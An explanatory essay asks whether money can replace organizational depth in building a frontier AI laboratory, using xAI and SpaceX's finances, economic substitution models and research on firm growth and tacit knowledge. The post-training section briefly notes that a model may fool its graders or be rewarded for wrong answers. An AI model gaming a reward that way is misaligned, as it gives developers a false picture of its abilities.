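# Whether money can replace organizational depth in building frontier AI

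## What it takes to build a frontier AI model, and what xAI is

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model that matches or comes close to the best capability available when it is released. Only a handful of companies make such models, and most took years to get there. DeepMind, which Google later bought, was founded in 2010, OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in March 2023, hired its founding researchers from older laboratories. By September 2024 it had a training cluster of 100,000 chips running in Memphis, Tennessee.

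The speed of that start raises the question of whether a very rich person or firm can buy hardware, suppliers and talent fast enough to skip the years in which other laboratories grew. One side of this question is capital, meaning money that its owner can spend at once on chips, sites, power, suppliers, salaries or whole companies. xAI has had plenty. SpaceX, the rocket company that now owns xAI, reported capital spending of $12.7 billion on its AI business in 2025 and another $7.7 billion in the first three months of 2026. These figures come from its draft prospectus for a sale of shares, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

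The other is organizational depth, which is whatever a laboratory has beyond money, machines and individually skilled people. It includes shared routines, software that has already worked in large training runs, teams used to working together, experience of past failures, and procedures for testing a model and deciding whether to release it.

### From raw data to a released model

Work on a model goes through several stages, which overlap and repeat. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, describes them, from collecting data to monitoring the model after release. The stages need different mixes of data, labour and compute (processing power), and sometimes different companies carry them out.

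Developers first gather an immense number of examples from across the internet. They and their data workers then remove duplicates and harmful or private material, and balance the topics and languages. People also label examples by hand. This work takes a lot of labour and filtering software, but relatively few chips. A company with money can easily hire labellers, but the knowledge of which data to keep is harder to buy, because a team learns much of it by training models on different mixtures and comparing the results.

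Pretraining uses the data to produce a model, which is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Software feeds the model text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), the model predicts the next token, and the software shifts the parameters slightly to make the right token more probable. This repeats over trillions of tokens. Engineers spread the arithmetic over thousands of GPUs, the processors used to train AI models, and network them into a training cluster. The GPUs have to exchange results constantly, so one slow or broken GPU can hold up the rest. A good part of the engineering goes into catching such faults and restarting from a saved copy of the model.

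This stage needs the most chips working together. The largest training runs probably exceeded 10^26 arithmetic operations in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of the expert review. They also use a lot of electricity. Nvidia rates its H100, a GPU that went on sale in 2022, at up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them can draw 70 megawatts, not counting the rest of the servers, the network and the cooling. The chips run day and night for weeks.

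A freshly pretrained model is good at continuing text but poor at following instructions, so developers post-train it. They fine-tune the model on example answers and then apply reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a grading program or another model scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This requires a supply of good tasks, graders that the model can't easily fool, and software that coordinates generating answers, scoring them and training on them. Designing the tasks, graders and software takes skilled people.

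Frontier laboratories seldom publish how long each stage takes, but smaller open projects do. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter model that took about 56 days to train on a cluster of 1,024 H100s, with about 47 days spent on pretraining and its follow-up stages and about nine on post-training. The team ran each post-training stage several times to test different settings. For one stage, a full set of trials needed only about 18 hours of computing but took several days because the cluster was unstable.

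The proportions vary considerably. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports roughly 235,000 GPU-hours (one GPU running for one hour) for pretraining, 12,000 for a middle stage and 4,000 for post-training. Both projects are far smaller than any frontier project, and a laboratory that relies heavily on reinforcement learning could divide its hours quite differently.

Developers test a model while they train it. Engineers score saved copies on standard questions and tasks. In the Olmo project, this scoring took a larger share of the computing during post-training, partly because reasoning models write long answers. Other testers look for hazards, such as help with cyberattacks, and that work depends more on specialists than on chips. After release, the company still needs hardware and power for inference (running the finished model to answer users) for as long as anyone uses it. It also needs staff to watch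 for misuse and faults, and someone with the authority to change or withdraw the model.

Published totals mostly cover the runs that worked. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists hours that add up to about 53,000 for the released version, excluding tests, discarded runs, retries and experimental branches. The excluded hours matter for organizational depth because an experienced team can avoid mistakes it made on its last model. A new team with enough money can pay for those mistakes, but it still loses the time they take.

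### Signs of organizational depth

Nobody can observe organizational depth directly, and inferring it from a laboratory's success or failure would make the argument circular. Assessing it requires signs that an outsider could check, at least in principle, before knowing how the laboratory's models turned out.

The most technical of them is how much of its hardware's capacity a laboratory uses. The usual measure is model FLOPs utilization (MFU), the useful arithmetic a training run performs as a percentage of the chips' theoretical maximum. MFU can be low even when every chip is switched on, because a GPU waiting for results from other GPUs draws power but does no useful arithmetic.

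*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports 39–42% utilization in small pretraining runs on 80 to 160 of Nvidia's GH200 chips. Each chip sustained around 400 trillion operations a second, which implies a maximum of a little under 10^15. If a laboratory used 100,000 such chips for a run of 10^26 operations, the run would take about 29 days at 40% utilization and nearly four months at 10%. The hardware bill would be the same in both cases, and the difference in time would be due largely to the software and the people who run it.

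MFU should be compared only between similar workloads and cluster sizes. EngGPT2's MFU stayed well below 10% throughout post-training, as its developers expected, because generating text step by step, synchronizing, evaluating and using small batches all leave the arithmetic units idle. A laboratory that does mostly reinforcement learning may therefore have a low MFU however competent it is. A high MFU is also easier to reach with a hundred chips than with a hundred thousand.

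The time between models is easier to observe because releases are public. A laboratory with working routines should be able to produce one model after another without starting over. It is harder to decide what counts as a new model. SpaceX counts four major versions of Grok, xAI's family of models, since the first in November 2023, and calls this one of the fastest cycles in the industry. The company chooses its own version numbers, so the count needs checking against how much each release improved on independent tests.

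Staff retention indicates whether a company is keeping its know-how, and investors care about it too. *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that a shareholder group complained to the US securities regulator in June 2026 that SpaceX's filing had left out the exodus of xAI's co-founders. A low departure rate can mislead, because staff may be staying only until their shares vest. Who leaves and whether the work continues without them probably matter more than the rate.

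A developer also needs release controls, which set the tests a model must pass, who can delay it, and what happens if something goes wrong afterwards. The Second Key Update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a strategy developers call defence-in-depth, which combines safeguards during training, at deployment and in later monitoring so that one failure does not expose users to the full harm. Outsiders can look for published test results, a written policy, and cases where the developer held a model back. A written policy alone is weak evidence, because a rich newcomer could have one drafted in a week.

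### What "replace" would mean

Economists have an exact way to say how far one input can replace another. Applied to a laboratory, the standard formula is:

Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)D^r]^(1/r)

Y is the laboratory's output, such as the quality of its models. K is capital, D is organizational depth, and a sets the weight on capital, between 0 and 1. The elasticity of substitution between capital and depth is 1/(1 − r). When it is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and plenty of one makes up for a shortage of the other. When it is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of one limits how much the other can contribute. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), a study of labour markets in developing economies, uses the same expression for AI and formal workers, where the elasticity measures how easily firms can swap one for the other when their relative prices change.

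If a = 0.5 and K and D both start at 1, Y is also 1. Suppose capital then rises tenfold while depth stays the same.

With an elasticity of 2, r is 0.5 and output is (0.5 × √10 + 0.5)², or about 4.3. With an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1 and the formula reduces to 1 divided by (0.5/K + 0.5/D), which gives about 1.8 at K = 10. Raising K further adds little, because 0.5/K shrinks towards zero and output approaches a limit of 2. At K = 100, output is 1.98, compared with about 30 when the elasticity is 2. The laboratory with the low elasticity gains more from depth. Doubling D while K stays at 10 raises its output from 1.8 to 3.3.

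The formula illustrates the question but does not measure xAI, because depth has no unit and the weight of 0.5 is arbitrary. A bigger problem is that the example holds D fixed, while much of the dispute about xAI is over whether D stays fixed. If hiring an experienced team also brings in its routines, the money has raised D as well as K.

The one serious attempt to estimate such an elasticity for AI laboratories covers a different pair of inputs, research labour and research compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines how the ratio of compute to staff changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The baseline estimate of the elasticity was 2.58, so compute and labour looked like strong substitutes. When compute was measured by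 the number of experiments it could support near the size of the laboratory's largest models, the estimate fell to −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make the two almost perfect complements.

The result flips because compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the decade, but the largest models grew so fast that the price of one full-scale experiment rose faster than wages did. Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which unit is right. Their data are also thin, since they assumed that research compute was a third of training compute at every firm in every year, based on one report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Capital pays for both of their inputs, chip time and salaries, and neither input measures organizational depth. Even a perfect estimate would therefore leave open what happens when a laboratory has lots of both and little history.

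### Entry, a place near the front, and the lead

Arguments about xAI also tend to shift between three things that money might buy. The first is entry to the field, which means a working laboratory that trains and releases its own general-purpose models. The second is a place close behind the leaders, with each new release only some months behind the best available model. The third is the lead, which means having the best model on tests run by outsiders for longer than a rival takes to release its next one.

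The formula shows why the answers can differ. Suppose depth stays at 1, entry requires an output of 1.5, and the lead requires 3. With an elasticity of 0.5, three times the starting capital is enough for entry, but no amount is enough for the lead. With an elasticity of 2, about six times the starting capital is enough for the lead. A newcomer's quick entry is therefore consistent with either elasticity, and only its later progress can show which one applies.

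SpaceX claims in its prospectus that within two years of its first release, Grok reached frontier-level performance on GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-written science questions, faster than other leading developers had reported. SpaceX made this claim while selling shares, and it concerns a single test. If accurate, it is evidence that xAI got near the frontier quickly, but it doesn't show whether xAI took the lead.

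### xAI in outline

The company has had three names, and "xAI" covers it at every date.

- March 2023: Elon Musk founds xAI with 11 researchers.
- November 2023: xAI releases Grok-1, its first model.
- September 2024: Colossus 1, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, is running in a former Electrolux factory in Memphis. SpaceX puts the time to bring its first part online at 122 days. Work on Colossus 2, a larger group of sites in Memphis and in Southaven, Mississippi, begins in 2025.
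- 28 March 2025: xAI takes over the parent company of X, the social network that Musk bought as Twitter in 2022.
- 2 February 2026: SpaceX, which Musk also controls, takes over xAI.
- 12 June 2026: SpaceX lists on the Nasdaq stock exchange and raises some $75 billion, a record for a first sale of shares according to KNBA's *SpaceX IPO makes history as largest ever* (2026).
- July 2026: xAI becomes SpaceXAI, by the dating in The Standard's *Elon Musk renames SpaceXAI to SpaceX Super Intelligence*. Cybernews' *Musk renames SpaceXAI following Trump's “super intelligence” demand* puts this change in February, at the time of the takeover.
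- October 2026: SpaceXAI becomes SpaceX Super Intelligence. Musk agreed to the change on 4 October, after President Trump had pushed for "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as Khaleej Times' *Musk renames SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI after Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ push* (2026) reported.

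## The case that money can buy a frontier laboratory

In July 2024, sixteen months after founding xAI, Musk told the podcaster Jordan Peterson that he hoped to release Grok-3 by December, and that it should then be the most powerful AI in the world. Hetzner (2024) reports in *Elon Musk's just fired up Colossus* that xAI had trained Grok-2 on about 15,000 H100s, and that some chatbot rankings already placed it among the best models. Grok-3 would get a cluster nearly seven times as large. Musk also thought that most projects move far slower than they have to, and told the podcaster Lex Fridman that August, "However fast you think it can be done, it can be done faster."

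SpaceX made the same case to investors two years later in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a version of its draft prospectus filed on 1 June. It expects whoever can add computing capacity fastest to lead in AI. It sees chips, data centres and power as the limits, and concludes that "the future of AI will be determined by the control of the physical stack".

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks chips and data centres, came to a similar view from outside the company. In *xAI's Colossus 2* (September 2025), Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou judged xAI "positioned to leapfrog most rivals again on compute" and thought it might have a chance of reaching human-level AI first. They based this partly on an unusual method of reinforcement learning, not on hardware alone.

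Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, praised the Memphis build on a podcast in October 2024. He said a cluster of that size would normally take about three years to plan and another year to get working. Huang sells the chips, so he has an interest in rich newcomers believing they can build such clusters quickly. He also said Musk was the only person he knew of who could have done it, which counts against the view that money made it possible.

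Put together, these statements make an argument in four steps:

1. A model's capability depends mainly on how much compute goes into it.
2. The know-how for using compute spreads, through published papers and through people who change employer.
3. Suppliers sell clusters nearly complete, along with the power to run them.
4. So what a newcomer lacks is money, and the willingness to spend it quickly.

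### Compute in place of experience

Few people in the field doubt that more compute helps. SpaceX goes further and claims that for complex reasoning, compute correlates directly with the quality of the result. It argues that reasoning models, which appeared in 2024, give better answers when they spend more processing time on a question. It also argues that cheap compute allows more frequent training and larger models, which attract more users, whose demand justifies building more capacity.

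The computer scientist Richard Sutton wrote in a 2019 essay that general methods able to exploit growing computing power had repeatedly beaten methods built on human expertise. If that holds for language models too, much of an older laboratory's accumulated knowledge will lose its value as computing clusters grow.

More hardware can make up for less skill. A training run that takes 100 days on 15,000 GPUs takes 15 days on 100,000, provided MFU stays the same. If the newcomer's poor software halves MFU, the run still takes only 30 days on the larger cluster.

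The spare capacity also helps with experience, because a newcomer with enough chips can try many data mixtures and settings at once and make several years' worth of mistakes in a few months. This is probably the best reply to the objection that experience takes time, but it applies only to experiments that can run in parallel. When each trial depends on the last one's result, more chips shorten the trials, but the team still has to wait for each one to finish. Adding chips also won't help a team notice that its grading program rewards wrong answers.

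### Know-how that changes employer

The claim that know-how spreads carries the most weight. Without it, a buyer who gets everything else right ends up owning a data centre.

Much of this know-how probably does spread. xAI's founding researchers brought theirs from older laboratories, and open projects such as Olmo 3 publish their training recipes in detail. A buyer can also acquire a whole company. In April 2026 SpaceX obtained an option to buy Cursor, which makes an AI tool for writing software, for $60 billion in shares, or to pay $10 billion in fees if it dropped the option. It wanted Cursor partly for its records of how programmers use the tool, which are good training material for Grok. SpaceX went ahead with the purchase, and *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) lists Cursor among the reasons AI revenue grew in the third quarter.

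But rivals can hire back the experienced people a newcomer recruits. SpaceX warns investors that it has lost new employees before it saw any benefit from recruiting and training them, and that a tight labour market has made hiring harder, particularly in AI. According to The Decoder's *Semianalysis says Colossus 2 puts xAI ahead of Meta and Anthropic*, SemiAnalysis had earlier praised xAI's research talent but found high turnover, which it linked to a culture of 12-hour days and seven-day weeks.

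The argument fails if researchers leave before their colleagues have learned what they know, or if the valuable knowledge is held by teams and doesn't move with individuals. The clearest sign of either would be a laboratory that trails its rivals through several generations of models despite having more compute and equally well-regarded researchers.

SpaceX's income is a weaker sign in the same direction. Its AI revenue comes mainly from renting capacity to other developers, including Anthropic and Google. Sriram (2026), in *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*, compares the business to a cloud provider more than to an AI laboratory. We would expect this if xAI had bought the chips and not the know-how, but a sensible owner would also rent out spare chips whatever the state of its research. The rental income is fairly good news for a prospective buyer, because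 a cluster keeps earning money even if the laboratory disappoints.

### A cluster from the catalogue

The claim about suppliers has better support. Nvidia sells its GB200 chips in racks of 72 that work as one unit, so the buyer doesn't have to design that part of the network. SpaceX buys all its GPUs on ordinary purchase orders and has no long-term contract with its chip suppliers. Power generation can also be rented. Ontiveros and colleagues found that Solaris Energy Infrastructure, which rents out gas turbines, had about 400 of its 600 megawatts serving xAI.

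By one estimate, xAI installed 200 megawatts of cooling at Colossus 2 in six months, while Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI took 15 months to install a comparable amount. At that point Nvidia had already set chips aside for xAI, but xAI still had to raise the money to pay for them. This is the best single piece of evidence that money can buy a frontier laboratory, because a lack of cash was holding up the project.

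But it matters that Nvidia had set the chips aside. SpaceX warns that its suppliers also serve its competitors and may put them first. Hetzner reports that xAI got a head start in 2024 by taking chips already delivered to Tesla, Musk's car company, which planned to spend $3 billion to $4 billion with Nvidia that year. A buyer with as much money but no such connections might have waited much longer.

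Another problem is that the older laboratories can buy the same things. The Decoder reports that SemiAnalysis expected OpenAI to stay well ahead of xAI in total compute even after Colossus 2, and SpaceX concedes that some of its AI competitors have more money than it does. If all four steps of the argument are right, a rich newcomer can get close to the front, but to take the lead it would have to outspend companies that have both money and depth, or use its money better than they do.

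### What xAI has spent

SpaceX's accounts show what the attempt cost, but the AI segment, since renamed Super Intelligence, also includes the social network X. Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* reports that the segment took in $818 million in the first quarter of 2026, about a third less than Twitter alone took in during the quarter before Musk bought it.

The figures up to March 2026 come from the prospectus. For the second quarter, Fortune (2026) reported the capital spending and Barchart reported the operating loss.

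| Period | AI capital spending ($ billion) | AI operating loss ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| 2024 | 5.6 | 1.6 |
| 2025 | 12.7 | 6.4 |
| January–March 2026 | 7.7 | 2.5 |
| April–June 2026 | 15.8 | 1.3 |

SpaceX's capital spending in the third quarter of 2026 was $19.6 billion, of which $16.4 billion went to AI, according to Sriram. That brings AI capital spending since the start of 2023 to nearly $59 billion.

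The losses are a poor guide to what xAI cost. Most of the 2023 loss must belong to X, because xAI was less than a year old and SpaceX lists no computing capacity for the segment that year. Adding the losses to capital spending would also count the chips twice, since an operating loss includes depreciation, the gradual write-down of equipment already bought. SpaceX also reports earnings without depreciation and some other items, and by that measure the segment lost $1.2 billion in 2025. Adding capital spending brings the total for the year to about $14 billion, including X.

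xAI entered the field by releasing Grok-1 in November 2023. That year, it and X together spent $463 million on equipment and buildings, so xAI's own capital spending was at most that much. Salaries and any rented computing were additional costs. The two companies' cumulative capital spending reached $6.1 billion by the end of 2024, when Colossus 1 was running. By the end of 2025 it was $18.8 billion for about 0.8 gigawatts of capacity, or roughly $23 billion per gigawatt. That last figure is approximate because chips that SpaceX had paid for but not yet installed raise it, and leased equipment lowers it.

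Staying near the front has cost far more than getting there. AI capital spending in the first nine months of 2026 was about $40 billion, more than double the total for the three previous years. Some of that bought capacity for SpaceX to rent out, and these accounts don't show how much went toward staying near the front.

### Who could pay

xAI needed other people's money from early on. In May 2024 it raised $6 billion from investors that included the venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia Capital, the fund manager Fidelity, and Kingdom Holding, the company of the Saudi prince Alwaleed bin Talal. In September 2025 Ontiveros and colleagues had heard of a further round as large as $40 billion. They expected Gulf state funds to play a big part, and noted how hard it was for most investors to justify valuing xAI above Anthropic.

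The money from rockets and satellites was not enough either. SpaceX's accounts, which count xAI and X as part of the company for all of 2025, show $6.8 billion in cash from operations that year, about half of its capital spending on AI. Investors and lenders supplied another $26.4 billion. Morningstar's *SpaceX's IPO filing* reports that by the end of March 2026 SpaceX owed $29.1 billion and its cash had fallen from $24.7 billion to $15.9 billion in three months.

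The share sale in June replenished SpaceX's cash. StatementDog's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp (SPCX) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, a Chinese-language summary of the company's results call, puts the net proceeds at $85.7 billion, with another $25 billion from bonds. The commonly cited $75 billion for the sale probably excludes extra shares that the banks had an option to buy.

It isn't clear how fast SpaceX will spend this money. Fakti.bg's *SpaceX beats expectations with $14.6 billion in revenue* reports that the finance chief expects $35 billion to $40 billion of capital spending in the last quarter of 2026, while Sriram reports that SpaceX expects spending to stay near its third-quarter level. Sriram's account fits better with the analysts' forecast that Gerut cites, of about $70 billion for the full year, which leaves about $22 billion for the last quarter. The same analysts expect $197 billion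 in 2028.

Who could afford a frontier laboratory depends on its aim. Many billionaires and most large companies could pay for the roughly $500 million of equipment behind a first model. A cluster like Colossus 1 costs several billion dollars, and xAI showed that a start-up can raise that much if investors trust its founder. Spending at the 2026 rate of $16.4 billion a quarter is possible only for the largest technology companies, a few state funds, and firms that can sell shares to the public on SpaceX's scale. That rate would use up a private fortune of $100 billion in about 18 months.

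Even that assumes the owner can spend the fortune, and most great fortunes are in shares. Fortune (2026) reported that the listing briefly made Musk the world's first trillionaire, but that by early August SpaceX's share price had fallen by about half from its June peak, partly because investors worried about the AI spending. Musk can't sell any of his SpaceX shares until 2027, according to Gerut. Ontiveros and colleagues had expected him to borrow against his Tesla and SpaceX shares if xAI ran short, or to have Tesla invest more. Either way, the amount he could raise would depend on what lenders and shareholders thought his companies were worth.

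## The case that an organization takes years to grow whatever is spent

Long before language models existed, economists and management scholars studied how fast a company can grow. Several concluded that no company can buy everything it needs, and that building the rest takes time. If they are right, the share sales and loans that paid for xAI's chips did much less to build the laboratory that uses them. Their evidence comes from manufacturing, software and nuclear weapons, so it needs some adjusting before it applies to AI.

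### Newcomers take up the time of the people already there

Edith Penrose gave one reason in *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959). Lecture slides from Organizations and Markets (2009) reproduce the core of her argument, which is that a firm's existing managers limit how much it can expand in any given period because nobody outside has their experience of the firm and of each other. Newcomers gain that experience by working inside the firm, and insiders have to spend time on them. Once settled in, the newcomers can help with the next group, so Penrose's argument limits how fast a firm can grow but not how large it can become.

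Suppose each established member of a laboratory can bring one newcomer fully into the team per year. A laboratory that starts with 12 people then has at most 24 after one year and 192 after four. Higher salaries may attract better newcomers, but they don't speed up integration. If Penrose is right, a new AI laboratory that hires faster than this will have excellent researchers who duplicate each other's work and wait a long time for decisions.

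A rich buyer can get around part of Penrose's limit by hiring a team that already works together, or by buying a whole company, as SpaceX did with Cursor. Anthropic's founders had worked together at OpenAI, and their company reached the frontier within a few years. But the buyer's managers still have to learn what an acquired team can do. The limit also matters less if a small group can do the critical work.

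Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that a software project's cost rises with the number of people multiplied by the number of months, but its progress doesn't. New people need training, and everyone has to coordinate. If each person's work affects everyone else's, n people have n(n − 1)/2 links between them, so ten people have 45 links and 100 people have 4,950. If each link took both people an hour a month, a member of the ten-person team would spend nine hours a month on coordination, and a member of the 100-person team would spend 99.

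Brooks described a project planned for three people over four months. The first month's work takes two months, so the manager adds two people. One of the three experienced programmers spends the third month training them. Dividing the work again among five people also wastes some of what was already done and lengthens the testing. At the end of that month, well over seven person-months of work remain for five people to do in one month. The product is as late as if the manager had hired nobody. Brooks called his rule, that adding people to a late software project makes it later, an outrageous oversimplification.

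Brooks's rule is a poor guide to a laboratory that hires most of its people before a project starts. Good management also removes most of the communication links between people. If 100 people work in ten teams of ten and only the team leaders coordinate between teams, there are 495 links instead of 4,950. A new laboratory can also copy tested software that Brooks's programmers would have had to write. Small teams, as Brooks himself pointed out, can be too slow for large projects. OS/360 took about 5,000 person-years, and he estimated that even ten brilliant programmers would have needed ten years to build it, after generous allowances for their skill and easy communication.

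Brooks's argument holds up better for testing, because one fault often hides another and people have to find them in order. He set aside half of a project's schedule for testing and a sixth for writing code. An AI laboratory probably can't avoid this delay by hiring more people either, since some faults in a training system appear only when the whole cluster runs together.

### What happens when a laboratory spends faster

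*Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage* (Dierickx and Cool, 1989) compares know-how to the water in a bathtub. Spending is the flow from the tap, and a leak represents knowledge going out of date. A company can double its research budget in an afternoon, but its know-how, like the water level, takes time to rise.

They also argue that research spending has time compression diseconomies, meaning that building know-how in less time costs more or gives a worse result. Spending at a steady rate adds more know-how than spending at twice the rate for half the time. They cite studies of industrial research from the 1960s and compare the effect to business students, who may not learn as much in one year as in two even if the school doubles everything else.

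Suppose the know-how a laboratory gains in a year is the square root of its spending in billions of dollars. Four years at $1 billion a year produce 4 units. Spending the same $4 billion in one year produces only 2, and getting 4 units that year would take $16 billion. The square root is an arbitrary choice, but the example shows that diminishing returns alone make speed expensive, not impossible, and a buyer with enough money may be happy to pay four times as much to save three years. Dierickx and Cool also note that many assets don't build up in this way. Experiments that can run side by side on a large cluster may be a partial exception.

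Some things, however, cannot be bought at any price. Dierickx and Cool give dealer loyalty and customer trust as examples, and quote the economist Kenneth Arrow's remark that anyone who has to buy trust already has doubts about what they bought.

Two heads of AI laboratories have made a similar argument about researchers. In July 2025, when Meta was offering very large pay packages to rivals' staff, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told the Big Technology podcast that a shared sense of mission can't be bought and that Meta was trying to buy it. Earlier that month Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, had told his staff that missionaries would beat mercenaries. Both men had an interest in saying this because they were trying to keep their own employees. Their claim is also narrower than Dierickx and Cool's, since people who came for the money can still build good routines together if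 they stay long enough.

Dierickx and Cool add that having know-how often makes it easier to gain more. In a January 2025 essay on export controls, which Whitfill and Wu quote, Amodei argued that a temporary lead in AI could become durable because AI systems can eventually help make better ones. He was writing about the United States and China, but his argument would also apply to a laboratory that starts late.

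A newcomer benefits if methods go out of date quickly, because an older laboratory then loses much of what it learned. Dierickx and Cool think a lead is extremely hard to keep when know-how both decays fast and costs more to build in a hurry, unless the leader can replace its know-how more cheaply than its rivals can.

A newcomer may also find a way to do without the asset. Canon made part of Xerox's large network of repair technicians worthless by designing photocopiers that needed less service. Sutton's argument about computing power implies that compute can do the same to accumulated expertise. But Canon relied on research ability that it had already built up. Dierickx and Cool also don't expect purchases alone to give anyone a lasting lead, because rivals can buy whatever a newcomer can buy on the open market.

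### Learning from other laboratories

In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) argue that a company's ability to recognize the value of outside information, take it in and put it to commercial use depends on what it already knows. Students who already knew the programming language Pascal, for instance, learned a second language, LISP, much more effectively than beginners did. Companies that do their own research are likewise better at using other people's. This would limit how many years a newcomer to AI could save by reading published papers and open software, even though they contain much of the field's know-how.

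They also argue that a company can buy this ability only to a limited extent by hiring people, paying consultants or acquiring other companies, because it needs people who know both the technical field and the company's own needs and procedures. They cite a 1982 study by Lee and Allen that found considerable delays before new technical staff were fully integrated. One brilliant recruit is not enough, because colleagues need some background to understand what the recruit tells them.

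On this view, a new laboratory could read all the same papers as OpenAI and still waste months on the wrong ones. A paper may report that a method worked but not when it fails, and people who have tried similar methods will notice the omission sooner.

The argument about hiring applies less well to xAI. Cohen and Levinthal were thinking of recruits who join an established company and have to fit in with its factories and other departments. xAI's founding researchers had no existing organization to fit into and could set up routines they already knew, but nobody could tell them which of those routines would suit the new company.

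Cohen and Levinthal also describe what they call lockout. A company that doesn't invest early in a fast-moving field may fail to see the importance of later discoveries, and catching up gets more expensive the longer it waits. Recent AI history is hard to reconcile with a strong version of this claim. Whitfill and Wu include DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, among the four leading laboratories in their data, although its figures begin only in 2023. But DeepSeek's owner, a hedge fund, had worked on machine learning for years before that, so this example doesn't rule out a weaker version.

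Prior knowledge matters less when outside knowledge is easier to learn. In the extreme case that Cohen and Levinthal consider, anyone can use outside knowledge without special expertise, and a company's own research adds nothing to its ability to learn. Open training recipes and working code move parts of AI towards that extreme. Age can even be a handicap, since a 1982 study by Katz and Allen found that project groups communicated less with outsiders the longer they had been together. Cohen and Levinthal suggest that a shared specialist language may eventually block outside ideas.

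### Know-how that nobody has written down

In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi observed that people know things they can't put into words. A cyclist may ride well with no idea, or the wrong idea, of how she keeps her balance. People usually pick up this tacit knowledge through practice or from someone who has it. If training a frontier model depends on it, a newcomer can read every paper and still lack knowledge that the older laboratories have.

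The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, drew on the bomb's history and its designers' recollections to argue that tacit knowledge is crucial to building one. They summarized the history in a newspaper article the same year, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who was spying for the Soviet Union, handed over a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb that the United States was about to test. Soviet designers set out to copy it, with some of Europe's best physicists and Stalin's full support, but took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original.

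The British case resembles xAI's more closely, because several British scientists had worked on the American bomb. Britain also tried to copy it, but took longer than the Americans and ended up with a significantly different design. Iraq later bought key equipment but needed time to learn to run it, and had not solved all its problems by the Gulf War of 1991.

A new AI laboratory with the pioneers' former staff and the best equipment should need less time than the pioneers did, although this record suggests it would need about as long. The Soviet Union had to produce its own plutonium in a country devastated by war, which accounts for an unknown part of the four years, whereas xAI could order its chips from a supplier. xAI released Grok-1 eight months after it was founded, though that model was well behind the best ones of the time.

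Software also differs from a bomb because it can be copied for free, and the copy works exactly like the original. A researcher who knows that a method works can often rebuild it in a few days, and colleagues can then use it without understanding it. A failed training run gives results quickly, whereas nuclear tests are rare. Methods also leak, and a leaked training recipe is probably worth more to a skilled team than Fuchs's sketch was, because the team can try it immediately.

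But copying a program doesn't give people the judgement needed to use it. American bomb designers had simulation programs of up to a million lines, yet they insisted to MacKenzie and Spinardi that the programs didn't remove the need for human judgement. The country had only a few dozen fully experienced designers. An AI laboratory may need similar judgement when a long training run starts to go wrong and someone has to decide whether to stop it, change a setting or wait.

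Another American experiment points the other way. Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb* describes how the Livermore weapons laboratory asked three young physicists, chosen for their lack of weapons background, to design a bomb from unclassified material. They produced a design. However, they never had to build it, and when they wanted to run a test, they described it in writing and experienced designers, who had the tacit knowledge they lacked, worked out the result.

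MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that a country willing to take shortcuts could build a crude nuclear weapon reasonably quickly, and that South Africa to some extent did so. This suggests that in AI, the need for tacit knowledge may be a much smaller obstacle to releasing a working model than to making the best one.

### Can more compute make up for fewer researchers?

The arguments so far are mostly qualitative. Whitfill and Wu's two conflicting estimates put numbers on a related question that matters to a newcomer with more chips than experienced staff. They were studying whether AI systems that do research could improve themselves rapidly without extra chips.

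They assume that a laboratory picks the cheapest mix of compute and staff for the amount of research it wants to do. The substitution formula then leads to this equation:

ln(K/L) = σ ln(w/r) + constant

If the average wage doubles relative to the price of compute, a laboratory whose elasticity of substitution between research compute and staff is 2.58 will use about six times as much compute per employee. With an elasticity of 0.5, it will use only 1.4 times as much.

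Whitfill and Wu took staff numbers from PitchBook, a business data company whose estimates don't separate researchers from other employees. They took wages from the accounts of DeepMind and OpenAI where possible, and otherwise from sources such as job advertisements and salary websites. They took the price of compute from GPU rental rates.

Their second version counts near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, so that a laboratory needs more research compute as its largest models grow. They repeated both versions with different data and methods:

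| Data or method | Observations | Elasticity, raw compute | Elasticity, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 27 | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 16 | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 27 | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for two-way effects | 27 | 2.77 | 0.13 |

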